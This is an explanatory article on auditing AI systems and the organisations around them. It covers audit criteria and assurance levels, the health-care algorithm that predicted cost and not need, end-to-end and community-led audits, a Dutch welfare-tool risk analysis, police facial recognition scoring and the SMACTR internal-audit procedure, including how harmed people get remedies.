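# Auditing AI systems and the people and institutions around them, including remedies for harmed users

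## What an AI audit is and why the model alone is too narrow

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of an organisation that builds or uses one, against stated criteria. The auditor gathers evidence, judges it against those criteria and reports a conclusion that other people can rely on. The practice borrows heavily from financial auditing, in which independent accountants examine a company's private records so that investors don't have to rely on the company's own account of them. Some AI audits are compulsory. New York City requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. In other cases, a company invites an auditor in, or researchers audit a system on their own initiative.

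The narrowest audit examines only the model, the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. But how a model affects people also depends on the staff who read its scores, the rules for acting on those scores, the choice of what data to collect, and the complaint channels through which people can report harm or challenge a decision. Researchers call the whole arrangement a socio-technical system. The harms an auditor can find depend on how much of this system the auditor examines.

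### The four parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines an audit in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far an organisation meets the audit criteria. On this definition, an audit has four parts: criteria, evidence, judgement and a report. The criteria are requirements, which may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policy. The evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the criteria and that someone can verify. To reach a judgement, the auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to produce findings, then weighs the findings together. The report states the conclusion, often called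 the audit opinion, and explains what the auditor examined and why the conclusion follows.

Several activities that people loosely call audits lack one or more of these parts. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, provides evidence about a model, but a score of 87% does not show whether 87% is good enough for a hospital ward. In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to provoke failures. This can show that a failure is possible, but if they find none, they might still have found one with another week. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the leading AI developers, treats test suites and red-teaming as methods that an auditor uses within an audit.

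An organisation carries out an impact assessment before using a system, describing whom it may affect and what the organisation will do about the risks. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the version in the EU's AI Act, which requires certain deployers (organisations that use an AI system on people) to identify affected groups, assess risks and arrange redress. An auditor could check a year later whether the promised arrangements exist. Certification is a decision to attest that a product or organisation meets a standard, and an audit can provide the evidence for it. Under the AI Act, "notified bodies" assess whether some high-risk systems comply. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that these are independent organisations, designated by member states, that examine technical documentation and development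 procedures.

Even specialists use the word "audit" differently. Scheffler (2026), in *Opening AI's black box*, quotes the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote the book *Auditing AI* and describes an audit as a way of probing a system from outside, without direct access to its internals. Professional audit firms mostly ask for internal documents instead and check whether the organisation follows its own procedures. Both kinds of work fit the four-part definition, but they can reach quite different conclusions about the same product.

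### Who audits, and how sure they are

An organisation's own staff carry out an internal, or first-party, audit, and they need to be separate from the team that built or runs the system. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) suggests that "evaluation" is a better name for a product team checking its own work. Second-party and third-party audits are external. A second-party audit comes from someone with a stake in the organisation, typically a customer, such as a hospital that examines the company selling it diagnostic software. A third-party audit comes from a body independent of both the organisation and its customers. ISO includes certification audits and audits required by statute in this group.

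An auditor can be paid by the organisation it audits and still count as third-party, but the payment can bias its judgement. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) discusses this danger as "audit capture". Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend not to trust internal auditors' findings, partly because organisations rarely publish them.

Auditors also state how confident they are in their conclusions. Reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence, and limited assurance means less. Brundage and colleagues adapt the distinction to AI developers. Their limited-assurance audit takes a few weeks to a few months and focuses mostly on one system, which the auditors query much as a customer would, with a modest amount of internal information. Their equivalent of reasonable assurance takes months at least, and auditors also read internal safety documents,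 interview staff across departments and repeat some of the company's own tests. Even then, they are more likely to catch honest mistakes than deliberate deception. The level of assurance measures confidence in the conclusion, so an auditor can give high assurance that an organisation's safeguards are poor.

### Testing controls, testing outcomes

Suppose a welfare agency requires a caseworker to review every automated refusal. In a control test, the auditor checks that this safeguard exists and operates by confirming that the rule is in the manual and that a caseworker signed each refusal in a sample of files. In a substantive test, the auditor checks the outcomes directly by taking a sample of refusals and reassessing whether each applicant was entitled to the money. Many refusals could be wrong even if a caseworker had signed every one.

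For either kind of test, auditors gather evidence in five classic ways, which Solarova and colleagues trace to the standards of financial auditing. The AI examples below are illustrations.

| Technique | What the auditor does | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines records, documents, code or settings | Opens the configuration of a hiring tool to see which score triggers automatic rejection |
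| Observation | Watches others carry out a process | Sits beside caseworkers to see whether they ever overrule the software |
| Inquiry | Questions people who know the system | Asks engineers why they trained the model to predict one outcome and not another |
| Confirmation | Obtains corroboration directly from third parties | Writes to benefit claimants to ask whether the agency's notice of an error reached them |
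| Re-performance | Carries out a procedure again, independently | Reruns a developer's safety test and compares the result with the published one |

The techniques differ in how much the auditor has to trust the audited organisation. Inspection and inquiry rely on the organisation's documents and on what its staff choose to tell the auditor, either of which can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who accepted those explanations as evidence of how the recommendations worked would have been misled.

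Financial auditors developed these techniques for ledgers and approval procedures, where a control that works today will usually work tomorrow unless someone changes it. A recommendation system's output varies from user to user and changes as their behavior changes, so Solarova and colleagues want auditors to also run tests with simulated users and record what the system shows them.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

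The case that best shows why auditing the model alone is too narrow comes from a study published in *Science* in October 2019. It examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which gave people with complex illnesses extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments. Places were expensive, so hospitals used an algorithm to rank patients. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

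Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, used one large academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified anyone scoring above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary-care doctor, who considered whether the programme would help them. The researchers had no contact with the software's manufacturer until they had finished. The hospital gave them unusually good access, which let them see the algorithm's inputs, its scores, what it was trained to predict, and what happened to the patients afterwards.

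At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Around the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

The cause was the algorithm's prediction target, or label. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Sicker patients usually cost more because they receive more treatment, but only if they can get it. Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to well-documented possible reasons, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and the way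 doctors perceive and treat Black patients, but they could not determine how much each contributed to the gap. Whatever the reasons, the algorithm underestimated the needs of patients who received too little care.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those whom the algorithm selected automatically. The researchers then simulated a selection with no health gap between Black and White patients at the cut-off. They swapped a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of selected patients to 46.5%.

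The second figure, 46.5%, is the Black share that equal sickness at the cut-off would produce. Ragnedda and Ruiu present it as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the study tested that change separately and found a smaller shift. Its researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data. Among the highest-scoring 3% of patients, the Black share was 14.1% with a model that predicted total cost, 21.0% with one that predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% with one that predicted active chronic conditions.

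### Why an accuracy test would have passed it

An auditor who tested whether the model did its stated job would have found little wrong. Let R be the risk score and Y some outcome. The score is calibrated across race for that outcome if

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black],

that is, if White and Black patients with the same score go on to have the same average Y. When Y is cost, the condition roughly held. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995; in the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. When Y is the number of chronic conditions, the condition failed.

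Ranking models by accuracy would have made matters worse. Patients in the cost-trained model's top 3% accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the top group of the model trained on illness. Judging the models on cost prediction would therefore favor the one that selected fewer Black patients. The Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to compare the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, including this one.

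A control test would also have been falsely reassuring. The algorithm excluded race, and an auditor could have confirmed this from the list of inputs and recorded a working safeguard.

Review by doctors was meant to be another safeguard, but it had little effect on the share of Black patients in the programme. Of the patients who ended up in it, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within the same score bands would have produced 26.9%. An audit that noted only that a physician reviews the recommendation would have missed this.

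This is still a finding about a model, and a better model test might have caught it, since the disparity is plain in the numbers once someone checks the scores against illness. But an auditor looking only at the model would have no reason to make that check. The reason comes from the purpose of the programme and from knowledge of who gets treated in American hospitals, and the check required health records as well as insurance claims. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". A later guide for reviewers of medical software, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, includes a question drawn from this case: whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

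Brundage and colleagues call the general mistake an abstraction error, in which an auditor assesses one component correctly but misjudges the risk by treating that component as the whole system. A wider audit costs more, needs more access, and takes in some things that are hard to measure. Diakopoulos, drawing on earlier research, cautions that certain effects of AI on society appear only over long periods and are not suited to auditing at all. The health-care case supports the fairly modest rule that an auditor should at least follow the system from the choice of what to predict through to what happens to the person.

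### Fixing a system and remedying a person

The manufacturer responded quickly and constructively when the researchers contacted it. It repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build improvements into a future version of the product.

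All of it concerned future patients. Obermeyer and colleagues describe no effort to find patients who had already been passed over because of the old scores, tell them, or offer them a place. The hospital had much of what it needed to find them, since it held a score and a medical record for each patient in each year, and the simulation worked by identifying Black patients who were sicker than White patients selected ahead of them.

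Changing the label is mitigation, which reduces the chance or size of future harm. A remedy is something done for a person who has been harmed, such as correcting the decision, paying compensation, apologising or making sure it does not happen again. The two can overlap, because a harmed person may reasonably want to prevent a repeat. But a fairer score for someone else years later does not help a patient who went without a care nurse in 2014.

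Remedying the harm to patients would have been harder than fixing the software. Places were limited, eligibility rules and doctors' decisions also affected who got one, and nobody could prove which patients would have stayed healthier with the extra care. A hospital could still have reassessed the sickest people below the old cut-off and told them why.

The audit's criteria determine whether the auditor asks about any of this. In 2019 guidelines that Verma and colleagues quote, the European Commission's expert group on AI asked in the same passage for systems that auditors can examine and for "adequate and accessible redress". Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to verify that affected people can get the relevant information, challenge the data about them, reach a responsible human and receive a timely remedy. If the criteria covered only the algorithm, an auditor could have issued a positive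 opinion on the day a new label went into use without asking about the patients the old one had passed over.

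## Mapping the whole system before testing it

Before testing anything, an auditor has to decide what the audit covers, known as its scope. People with different interests want different scopes. A software supplier may prefer an audit of its model alone, while a benefit claimant cares about everything that happened between submitting the form and receiving a decision. *Making Algorithms Public* (2024), which discusses four attempts to audit algorithmic systems, calls scoping "contestable, negotiable, and political".

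The word "system" doesn't settle an audit's scope, because one AI system can contain several models, as Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) notes. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) sorted audits by type and found it hard to draw a clear line between narrow and broad ones. For example, a bias test looks narrow but can be part of a broad impact assessment.

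An auditor can map every part of the system that could contribute to a harm, choose which parts to test, and list the rest in the report as untested. Readers can then see which parts the conclusion covers.

### From the purpose to the people affected

The auditor starts by mapping the system's purpose, using the policy papers, business case and contract that explain what the organisation wanted and which alternatives it considered. These records are often incomplete. Computer Weekly's *Scrutinising AI requires holistic, end-to-end system audits* reports that Gemma Galdon-Clavell, director of the auditing firm Eticas, complained at a conference that people "don't document why things are done", so an auditor sees only the model. An auditor who does not examine the purpose can check only whether the model does its stated job, and the health-care algorithm that predicted cost would have passed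 that check.

The auditor finds out where each dataset came from, whom it covers, how old the records are and who labelled them. An auditor who skips this step can approve software that applies its rules correctly to an income figure two years out of date. The organisation may not have this information. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, told the same conference that technology companies often can't say whether their training data contains personal information.

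For the model, the auditor reads the documentation, examines the developer's tests and runs new ones. *AI Auditing* (2024), a checklist published by the European Data Protection Board, puts the model card, a structured description of a model, at the start of the auditing process. The choice of measure matters a great deal here. Radiya-Dixit (2022), in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, gives the example of a police camera that scans 10,000 faces and reports 10 matches with a watchlist, of which 7 are wrong:

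false positive rate = 7 / 10,000 = 0.07%

precision = 3 / 10 = 30%

Police forces often quote the false positive rate, which is tiny mainly because most people in a crowd are not on any watchlist. Precision, the share of matches that are correct, is more relevant to someone the camera has picked out. An auditor who doesn't examine the model at all can't tell whether bad outcomes come from the software or from how people use it.

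The interface is the part of the system that people see, such as a caseworker's screen, a feed or a refusal letter. Auditors usually study it through screenshots and usage logs. *Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023), a study of online advertising, found that in the first week participants viewed on average only 27% of the advertisements that reached their browsers, so an auditor who counted deliveries would have overstated their exposure nearly fourfold.

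The auditor next interviews the staff who act on the outputs, watches them work and counts how often they overrule the software. Shea Brown, chief executive of the auditing firm BABL AI, told the conference that most of the risk the firm finds lies where the algorithm interacts with a person. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of an unfair hiring manager who ignores the candidates that a fair algorithm suggests. An auditor who tested only the algorithm's scores would not see whom the manager hired.

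Contracts and inspection rights are the main evidence about suppliers. The Cambridge researcher Jat Singh describes an Australian case in which intellectual property restrictions prevented officials from inspecting a decision made by welfare software they had bought. The New South Wales government then added a term to its tenders requiring the company to hand over the information. If an auditor ignores suppliers, the audit may uncover a fault that nobody at the audited organisation has the right to examine or the power to correct.

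Complaint files are one of the best records of the organisation's errors, and they show what happened after a decision went wrong. The auditor lists every way people can complain, follows a sample of cases from receipt to outcome, and checks whether anyone looks for patterns across complaints.

Finally, the auditor speaks to the people affected, who are often not the users. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, gives the example of software that screens CVs. A human resources officer uses it, but the people it harms may be applicants from ethnic minorities. An auditor who never speaks to them will test only for the harms the auditor thought of.

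### End-to-end auditing at Eticas and AlgorithmWatch

Two European organisations, Eticas and AlgorithmWatch, call this kind of work end-to-end auditing, but they use the term differently. Eticas, which has both an auditing firm and a foundation, uses it for a procedure. Galdon-Clavell defines the audit as an inquiry that runs from the choice of training data to the point where a person handles the algorithm's decision or the decision otherwise affects someone. Taken literally, that definition leaves out complaints and what follows them, so an auditor who wants to examine remedies has to extend it.

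The community-led version has nine steps, and the first six come before any data collection. The auditor and the affected community choose a system, study its context and map everyone involved, from developers to people the system affects indirectly. They may also draw a "power map" of who can influence whom. They then work out what information they can legally obtain, build alliances with civil society groups and design the method. The last three steps are collecting data, analysing it and making recommendations.

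The method depends on what the auditors can access. If they can see the source code, they review it along with the training data. If they can't, they may set up simulated accounts (sock puppets), query a platform repeatedly under different conditions, or ask users to donate records of their activity. They can also compare an algorithm's predictions with what later happened, sometimes using records that a community group has kept because official statistics are too coarse.

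The community contributes knowledge as well as data. People who deal with a system every day may know its quirks and the workplace around it, and they can introduce the auditor to others who would not talk to a stranger. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues also recommend planning for action after the audit, including lawsuits. An audited company could reasonably object that an auditor who prepares a campaign with its critics is not neutral. Publishing the criteria before the results would partly answer this objection.

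*Why we need to audit algorithms and AI from end to end*, by Marsh for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, sets out an approach rather than a procedure or a finished audit. It follows generative AI from the decision to build a tool, through data, training and interfaces, to the business model and later updates. One example is the training that teaches chatbots to avoid harmful content. Companies including OpenAI and Meta outsourced the labelling of such content to Sama, whose workers in Kenya viewed extreme violence for between $1.30 and $2 an hour. At the other end of the chain, people use generative tools to make sexualised images of real women.

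The two ends are connected, because better labelling can reduce the abusive images. An auditor who tested only the outputs would record an improvement and never learn how the labellers had been treated. Because the task is so large, Marsh proposes dividing it among many groups, including labour organisations and groups that support abused women. That is sensible, although Marsh admits that these groups are already overstretched and that technology companies hold much of the information they would need.

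### Mapping a welfare system from a public register

An algorithm register is a public list in which a government body describes the algorithms it uses. In principle, it gives an outside auditor a ready-made first map. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) investigated how good that map was in one Dutch city, which they gave the pseudonym De Gemeente. Its register listed 18 systems in use and two that the city had retired.

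They chose Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide whether people qualify for welfare benefits. Avola is a business rule engine, so it applies written legal rules rather than learning patterns from data. The caseworker makes the final decision.

Eight people took part in the study: four municipal employees, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman, who mediates disputes between residents and the city, and two staff members of civil society organisations. The research team drafted a map from the register and some other documents and printed it on a large sheet. Six of the participants then each corrected and annotated a copy in one of two three-hour workshops, one for officials and one for outsiders. The team merged the six copies.

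Each group saw different gaps. The officials added the political chain of command, including the aldermen who commission Avola and the register and approve systems before use. The draft showed the city's own complaint procedure, and the civil society staff added routes through the data protection authority, the AI Act, the civil courts and the ombudsman. They also wondered whether the city's risk assessments still applied to the current version of the software, since the register recorded only that the city had done them. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One of them called the meeting between citizen and caseworker "the only human connection" on the map.

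The team then applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method with roots in industries such as aviation. It treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts start by naming the losses they want to prevent, such as refusing benefits to someone entitled to them. They draw who controls what, and what feedback comes back. Next they look for unsafe control actions, which include doing the wrong thing and failing to act when action is needed. From these they build loss scenarios, which are plausible chains of events that end in a loss. For Avola, they wrote four:

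- **The caseworker.** A database check returns old information about an applicant, and Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong facts. The caseworker regards the software as simply "the law", misses the error and refuses the claim. Time pressure, or the need to justify any departure from Avola's advice, could make this more likely.
- **The complaint.** The applicant complains, and the city passes the complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case. Staff treat each complaint separately and never pool them, so nobody notices that many people are reporting the same error. Nobody requests a change to the software, and the error continues.
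- **The ombudsman.** The applicant turns to the ombudsman, who wants to know how the developer translated the law into rules. The city's rights assessment mentions "legal tests" but gives no details, so the ombudsman can't give a proper answer.
- **The court.** A civil society group considers suing and requests the documents. They contain no error rates, which leaves the group without technical evidence.

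The complaint scenario is especially useful to auditors because an ordinary file review could miss the problem. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly refuses 300 people, 12 of them complain, and 12 different caseworkers each correct one decision. Every file looks fine, but the other 288 people still have no money, and the rule will go on refusing others. The auditor would have to sort the complaints by cause to see the pattern, and then find out whether anyone at the city had already done so.

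De Troya and colleagues inferred that this could happen, because the city did not track error metrics and the participants could not tell what the incident reports sent to Avola's developer contained. They did not observe it happening. In the rights assessment, the city described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", and the team found no evidence of rights violations there.

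The map is surely incomplete, because there were so few participants and none were benefit applicants or software developers. The scenarios are best read as a list of things to test. Still, the team could not have found them from the register alone, which suggests that an auditor should start with a register and then show it to people who disagree about the system.

### Changing what people see

A map shows where people interact with a system but not how it affects them. Lam and colleagues tried to measure these effects directly by combining two audits. In the algorithm audit, researchers vary an algorithm's inputs and record its outputs. In the user audit, they vary what reaches a person and record how that person responds.

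They used it to test the premise of targeted advertising, that people respond better to advertisements chosen for them. Of the 402 people who joined, 244 completed the two-week study. In the first week, a browser extension recorded the advertisements each person saw. In the second, it paired participants at random and replaced each person's advertisements with those meant for their partner, so people still saw realistic advertisements. The extension collected more than 500,000 advertisements in all, and participants filled in a survey after each week.

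On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, average interest fell from 3.89 for people's own advertisements to 2.74 for the swapped ones. The rating for how well the advertisements represented them fell from 4.10 to 2.77. So targeting worked better than no targeting, but people were still roughly indifferent to the targeted advertisements.

More surprisingly, people seemed to get used to the swap. After a week of seeing their partners' advertisements, participants rated them 16.9% more interesting than before, while interest in their own fell by 1.6%. Lam and colleagues suggest that much of the success of targeting may come from repetition, which would weaken the case for collecting so much personal data. The evidence for this is weaker than for the initial drop. In their statistical model covering both weeks, the change of week had a significant effect only on whether people recognised advertisements.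 They also swapped everyone's advertisements in the same week, so there was no comparison group.

Interest dropped more among women and non-binary participants than among men, and less among White participants than among Asian, Black and Hispanic participants. A ban on targeting might therefore disadvantage some groups more than others, and an auditor who studied only the algorithm could not have discovered this.

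The extension worked only in a desktop browser, so participants' phones presumably kept showing their usual advertisements. Some systems also shouldn't be tested this way. As Lam and colleagues note, researchers can't ethically have judges rule on real bail cases using different algorithms. An auditor could instead give judges or caseworkers invented case files, though these would be less realistic.

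### Scoring police facial recognition

Radiya-Dixit, then a visiting fellow at the University of Cambridge, wrote a checklist for an audit with a wide boundary. It has 41 yes/no questions about police use of facial recognition in England and Wales. Radiya-Dixit drew them from law, government guidance and research, and revised them after talking to 35 people from the police, government, universities and civil society. Each yes scores 1, with no partial credit. A no scores 0, as does any question whose answer the public can't find.

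In 2022 Radiya-Dixit applied it to three trials. In two, South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police each used live cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist. The third, a later trial by South Wales Police, tested a phone app that let officers photograph someone and search for a match. The totals below are sums of the published scores.

| Part of the checklist | South Wales, live cameras (2017–2019) | Metropolitan Police, live cameras (2016–2019) | South Wales, phone app (2021–2022) |
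|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standards | 3 of 19 | 1 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Technical reliability | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Human decision-making | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Expertise and oversight | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Total | 3 of 41 | 1 of 41 | 7 of 41 |

Radiya-Dixit concluded that all three fell short of minimum ethical and legal standards. The Court of Appeal had already ruled the South Wales live trial unlawful in 2020, partly because the force had no clear rules on whom it could put on a watchlist or where it could use the cameras. The audit went further, criticising the force for using the cameras at a peaceful protest and finding that 63% of the people attending its ethics committee's meetings belonged to the force.

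In the Metropolitan Police trial, only 19% of the software's matches were correct. Officers reviewed the matches before acting in order to catch mistakes, but of the matches they accepted and then checked with the person concerned, only 36% were correct. The equivalent figure in South Wales was 69%. None of the three trials gave harmed people a clear way to seek redress beyond the usual complaint procedures and the courts.

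The low totals partly reflect secrecy. The Metropolitan Police evaluated its software for bias but kept the results private, so it scored the same as a force that had never done an evaluation. This scoring is defensible if the purpose is to judge public accountability, but a total of 1 out of 41 does not prove that the force lacked 40 safeguards. The scores also describe trials that ended by 2022, so they can't be used to judge British policing today.

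### Whether a wide audit can be repeated

Critics often object that wide audits become vague. Two auditors may map the same system differently, focus on different concerns and reach different conclusions, which makes it hard to compare organisations or track one over time. The objection has some merit, as six people annotated the same draft map of Avola and produced six different maps. Vagueness also helps an organisation that has something to hide. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, from the German Marshall Fund, warns that audits without clear standards give false assurance and let the audited organisation take credit for work it hasn't done.

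A narrow boundary doesn't guarantee repeatable results, however. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), which reports an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, says that current algorithm audits may be hard to reproduce and their findings may soon go out of date. Many of these audits use automated accounts to test how a platform behaves, and the platform may behave differently next month. Some wider checks are easier to repeat. For example, any auditor can check whether a police force published an equality assessment before a trial began, and the answer won't change.

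The best reply to the objection is to set fixed criteria for each component. *Auditing LLMs* does something similar for large language models, with a three-layered scheme that audits the developer's governance separately from the model. Radiya-Dixit chose yes/no scoring partly so that different auditors would reach consistent results. A fair test of that consistency would have two auditors score the same deployment separately and compare their answers.

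Fixed criteria also have drawbacks. The police checklist has no weights, so publishing procurement contracts counts as much as testing for bias. Brown warned the conference that a rigid standard can turn an audit into box-ticking, so that people stop looking for harms. The experts there broadly wanted practical steps for every stage that could be adapted to each system.

Criteria for separate components can also miss failures between them. In the Avola complaint scenario, the complaints staff could pass by answering everyone on time, and the developer could pass by making every change the city requested, even though the city never requested the change that mattered. The auditor needs a criterion for the connection, such as whether a named person reviews the complaints as a group and reports patterns to someone who can change the software. This is as easy to check as any other criterion. The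 objection is therefore a good reason to publish the map and settle the criteria before testing begins, but not to leave out parts of the system.

### Questioning the objective

Some researchers want auditors to also question whether the system should exist. Jennifer Cobbe of the University of Cambridge argued at the conference that even a well-intentioned audit can't fix an inherently harmful system. More accurate facial recognition, for example, reduces wrongful stops but is also a better tool for mass surveillance. Radiya-Dixit insists that a good score would not justify using the technology, and supports a ban on police use in publicly accessible spaces.

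But auditors have no obvious authority to decide such things. Police forces say facial recognition helps them find missing people and serious offenders, and weighing that against privacy is a political choice. At the same conference, Michael Veale, a digital rights academic, objected to the European Commission handing value-laden questions to technical standards bodies. The same worry applies to a private auditing firm, especially one paid by the organisation it audits.

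But an auditor can examine an objective without deciding whether it is the right one, by checking who chose it, whether they recorded their reasons, and whether the system achieves it. Lam and colleagues examined whether targeted advertising achieves its objective, and found that the answer was more complicated than the industry assumes. Radiya-Dixit's checklist includes whether the police identified less intrusive alternatives and proved, with verifiable evidence, that facial recognition was strictly necessary compared with them. All three trials scored 0 on this item. Legislators and courts still have to decide whether the police should scan crowds at all, but they can decide better if they know that a force never made the comparison, or never published it.

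## Internal audit inside the organisation

An organisation's own auditors can map and test a system while its engineers are still building it, when changes are easy to make and the system hasn't yet harmed anyone. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and seven colleagues (2020) set out a widely cited procedure for doing this. Eight of the nine worked at Google. The group wanted auditors to check, before launch, whether a product met the ethical principles that the company had announced. They approvingly describe the work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

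The procedure is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact here is any document the project or the audit produces. To illustrate the stages, Raji and colleagues invented Company X, a consulting firm that builds AI for clients and has adopted five principles: transparency, justice, safety, responsibility and privacy. One client wants a tool to screen for child abuse, like those some child welfare agencies already use. The other, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., runs photo booths and wants the camera to take a picture when the customer smiles.

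### SMACTR stage by stage

| Stage | Main documents | Who produces them |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Statement of principles; product requirements | Product team |
| | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment | Auditors |
| Mapping | Map of the people involved; system overview; interview records; first failure analysis | Auditors, with help from the product and engineering teams |
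| Artifact collection | Model card; datasheet for each dataset | Product and engineering teams |
| | Checklist of required documents | Auditors |
| Testing | Test results; chart of ethical risks | Auditors |
| Reflection | Plan for reducing the risks | Auditors and engineers together |
| | Summary report, which condenses a file of all the documents | Auditors |

Raji and colleagues assign most of these documents to a team but don't say who should sign them, so a company that adopts SMACTR has to decide this itself. The head of audit could sensibly sign the summary report. An executive with the power to delay the launch could sign the risk plan, so that they could not later deny knowing about a risk it describes.

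During scoping, the auditors ask what the product is for, whom it could affect and what happened when others built something similar. They hardly examine the system itself. The intended use matters because the same algorithm might identify cats or tumours, and its errors would have very different consequences. For the photo booth, the worst likely outcome seems to be an annoyed or excluded customer. An error by the child abuse tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family. Raji and colleagues want a review board that includes independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because engineers may not notice their own assumptions.

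**Mapping.** The auditors record who worked on the system and what each person contributed, so that they know whom to ask later. They interview the engineers and look for values hidden in technical choices. For example, tuning the child abuse tool to miss fewer children usually means flagging more safe families, so the auditors make the team state which error it would rather risk. They also start listing possible failures, and the photo booth now looks less harmless because it may not work for some autistic people or for people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

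During **artifact collection**, the auditors check that the necessary documents exist. A datasheet, for example, describes how a dataset was collected and what it is suitable for. The datasheet for CelebA, the celebrity photographs used to train the smile detector, shows a fairly even gender split, with 58.1% labelled female, but 77.8% of the people were 45 or younger and 85.8% belonged to a single skin-tone group. If a document is missing, the auditors can require the team to write it or write it themselves. The second option is weaker because the auditors then rely on a record they created.

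Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions in checklists because people tend to tick the boxes without thinking. An internal auditor can ask an engineer to explain an answer, while an outsider working from public documents, as Radiya-Dixit did with the police checklist, often can't.

**Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the failures that seem most important. They show the smile detector images designed to confuse it. They give the child abuse detection tool a range of family profiles and alter details that correlate with race or income to see whether the score changes. They then rate each risk high, mid or low by likelihood and severity.

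**Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on what to change. For the photo booth, Company X could retrain the model on more varied faces, leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on, and explain how the booth handles face data. It could then approve the booth. Company X might put the child abuse screening tool on hold or cancel it.

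Raji and colleagues give engineers no number for how equal the error rates between groups have to be. Aviation has a numerical limit for a different kind of failure, allowing a critical system to fail at most once in a billion hours of use.

After the audit, the auditors present their findings to the company's leaders, who use the risk plan to decide whether to launch. The auditors advise but have no veto. Raji and colleagues also recommend testing products that are already in use and updating the failure analysis with the results.

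Throughout SMACTR, "remediation" means repairing the product. The procedure has no step for finding people harmed by an earlier version or correcting decisions about them. This omission is understandable because SMACTR was designed mainly for products that haven't launched, but a company auditing a live system would need to add such a step.

### Scoring failures, including a failed appeal

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard method in safety engineering, common in aerospace and medical devices. Engineers go through a design part by part and ask how each part could fail, what would happen if it did and how to prevent the failure. As far as Raji and colleagues knew, nobody had yet applied FMEA to the ethical risks of large commercial AI systems.

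They do not prescribe a numerical scale. In a common version, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), likelihood (L) and detectability (D). A high D means that the failure is hard to detect. The team multiplies the three scores:

risk priority number = S × L × D

The scores below are invented, for an agency that uses the child abuse tool.

| Possible failure | S | L | D | Risk priority number |
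|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool gives a low score to a child in danger | 10 | 3 | 6 | 180 |
| The tool gives a high score to a safe family | 8 | 6 | 4 | 192 |
| The tool attaches a stranger's records to a family | 8 | 2 | 5 | 80 |
| A wrongly flagged family appeals, and the reviewer rejects the appeal after looking at the same score | 8 | 4 | 9 | 288 |

The failed appeal ranks first because it is so hard to detect. A caseworker who visits a safe family may realise that the family's score was wrong. A wrongly rejected appeal leaves a file that looks like any other closed case, and the family may have nowhere else to go. The chart in SMACTR uses only severity and likelihood (S × L), which would put the failed appeal at 32, below the wrongly flagged family at 48. An auditor who cares about remedies therefore has good reason to keep the third score, for difficulty of detection.

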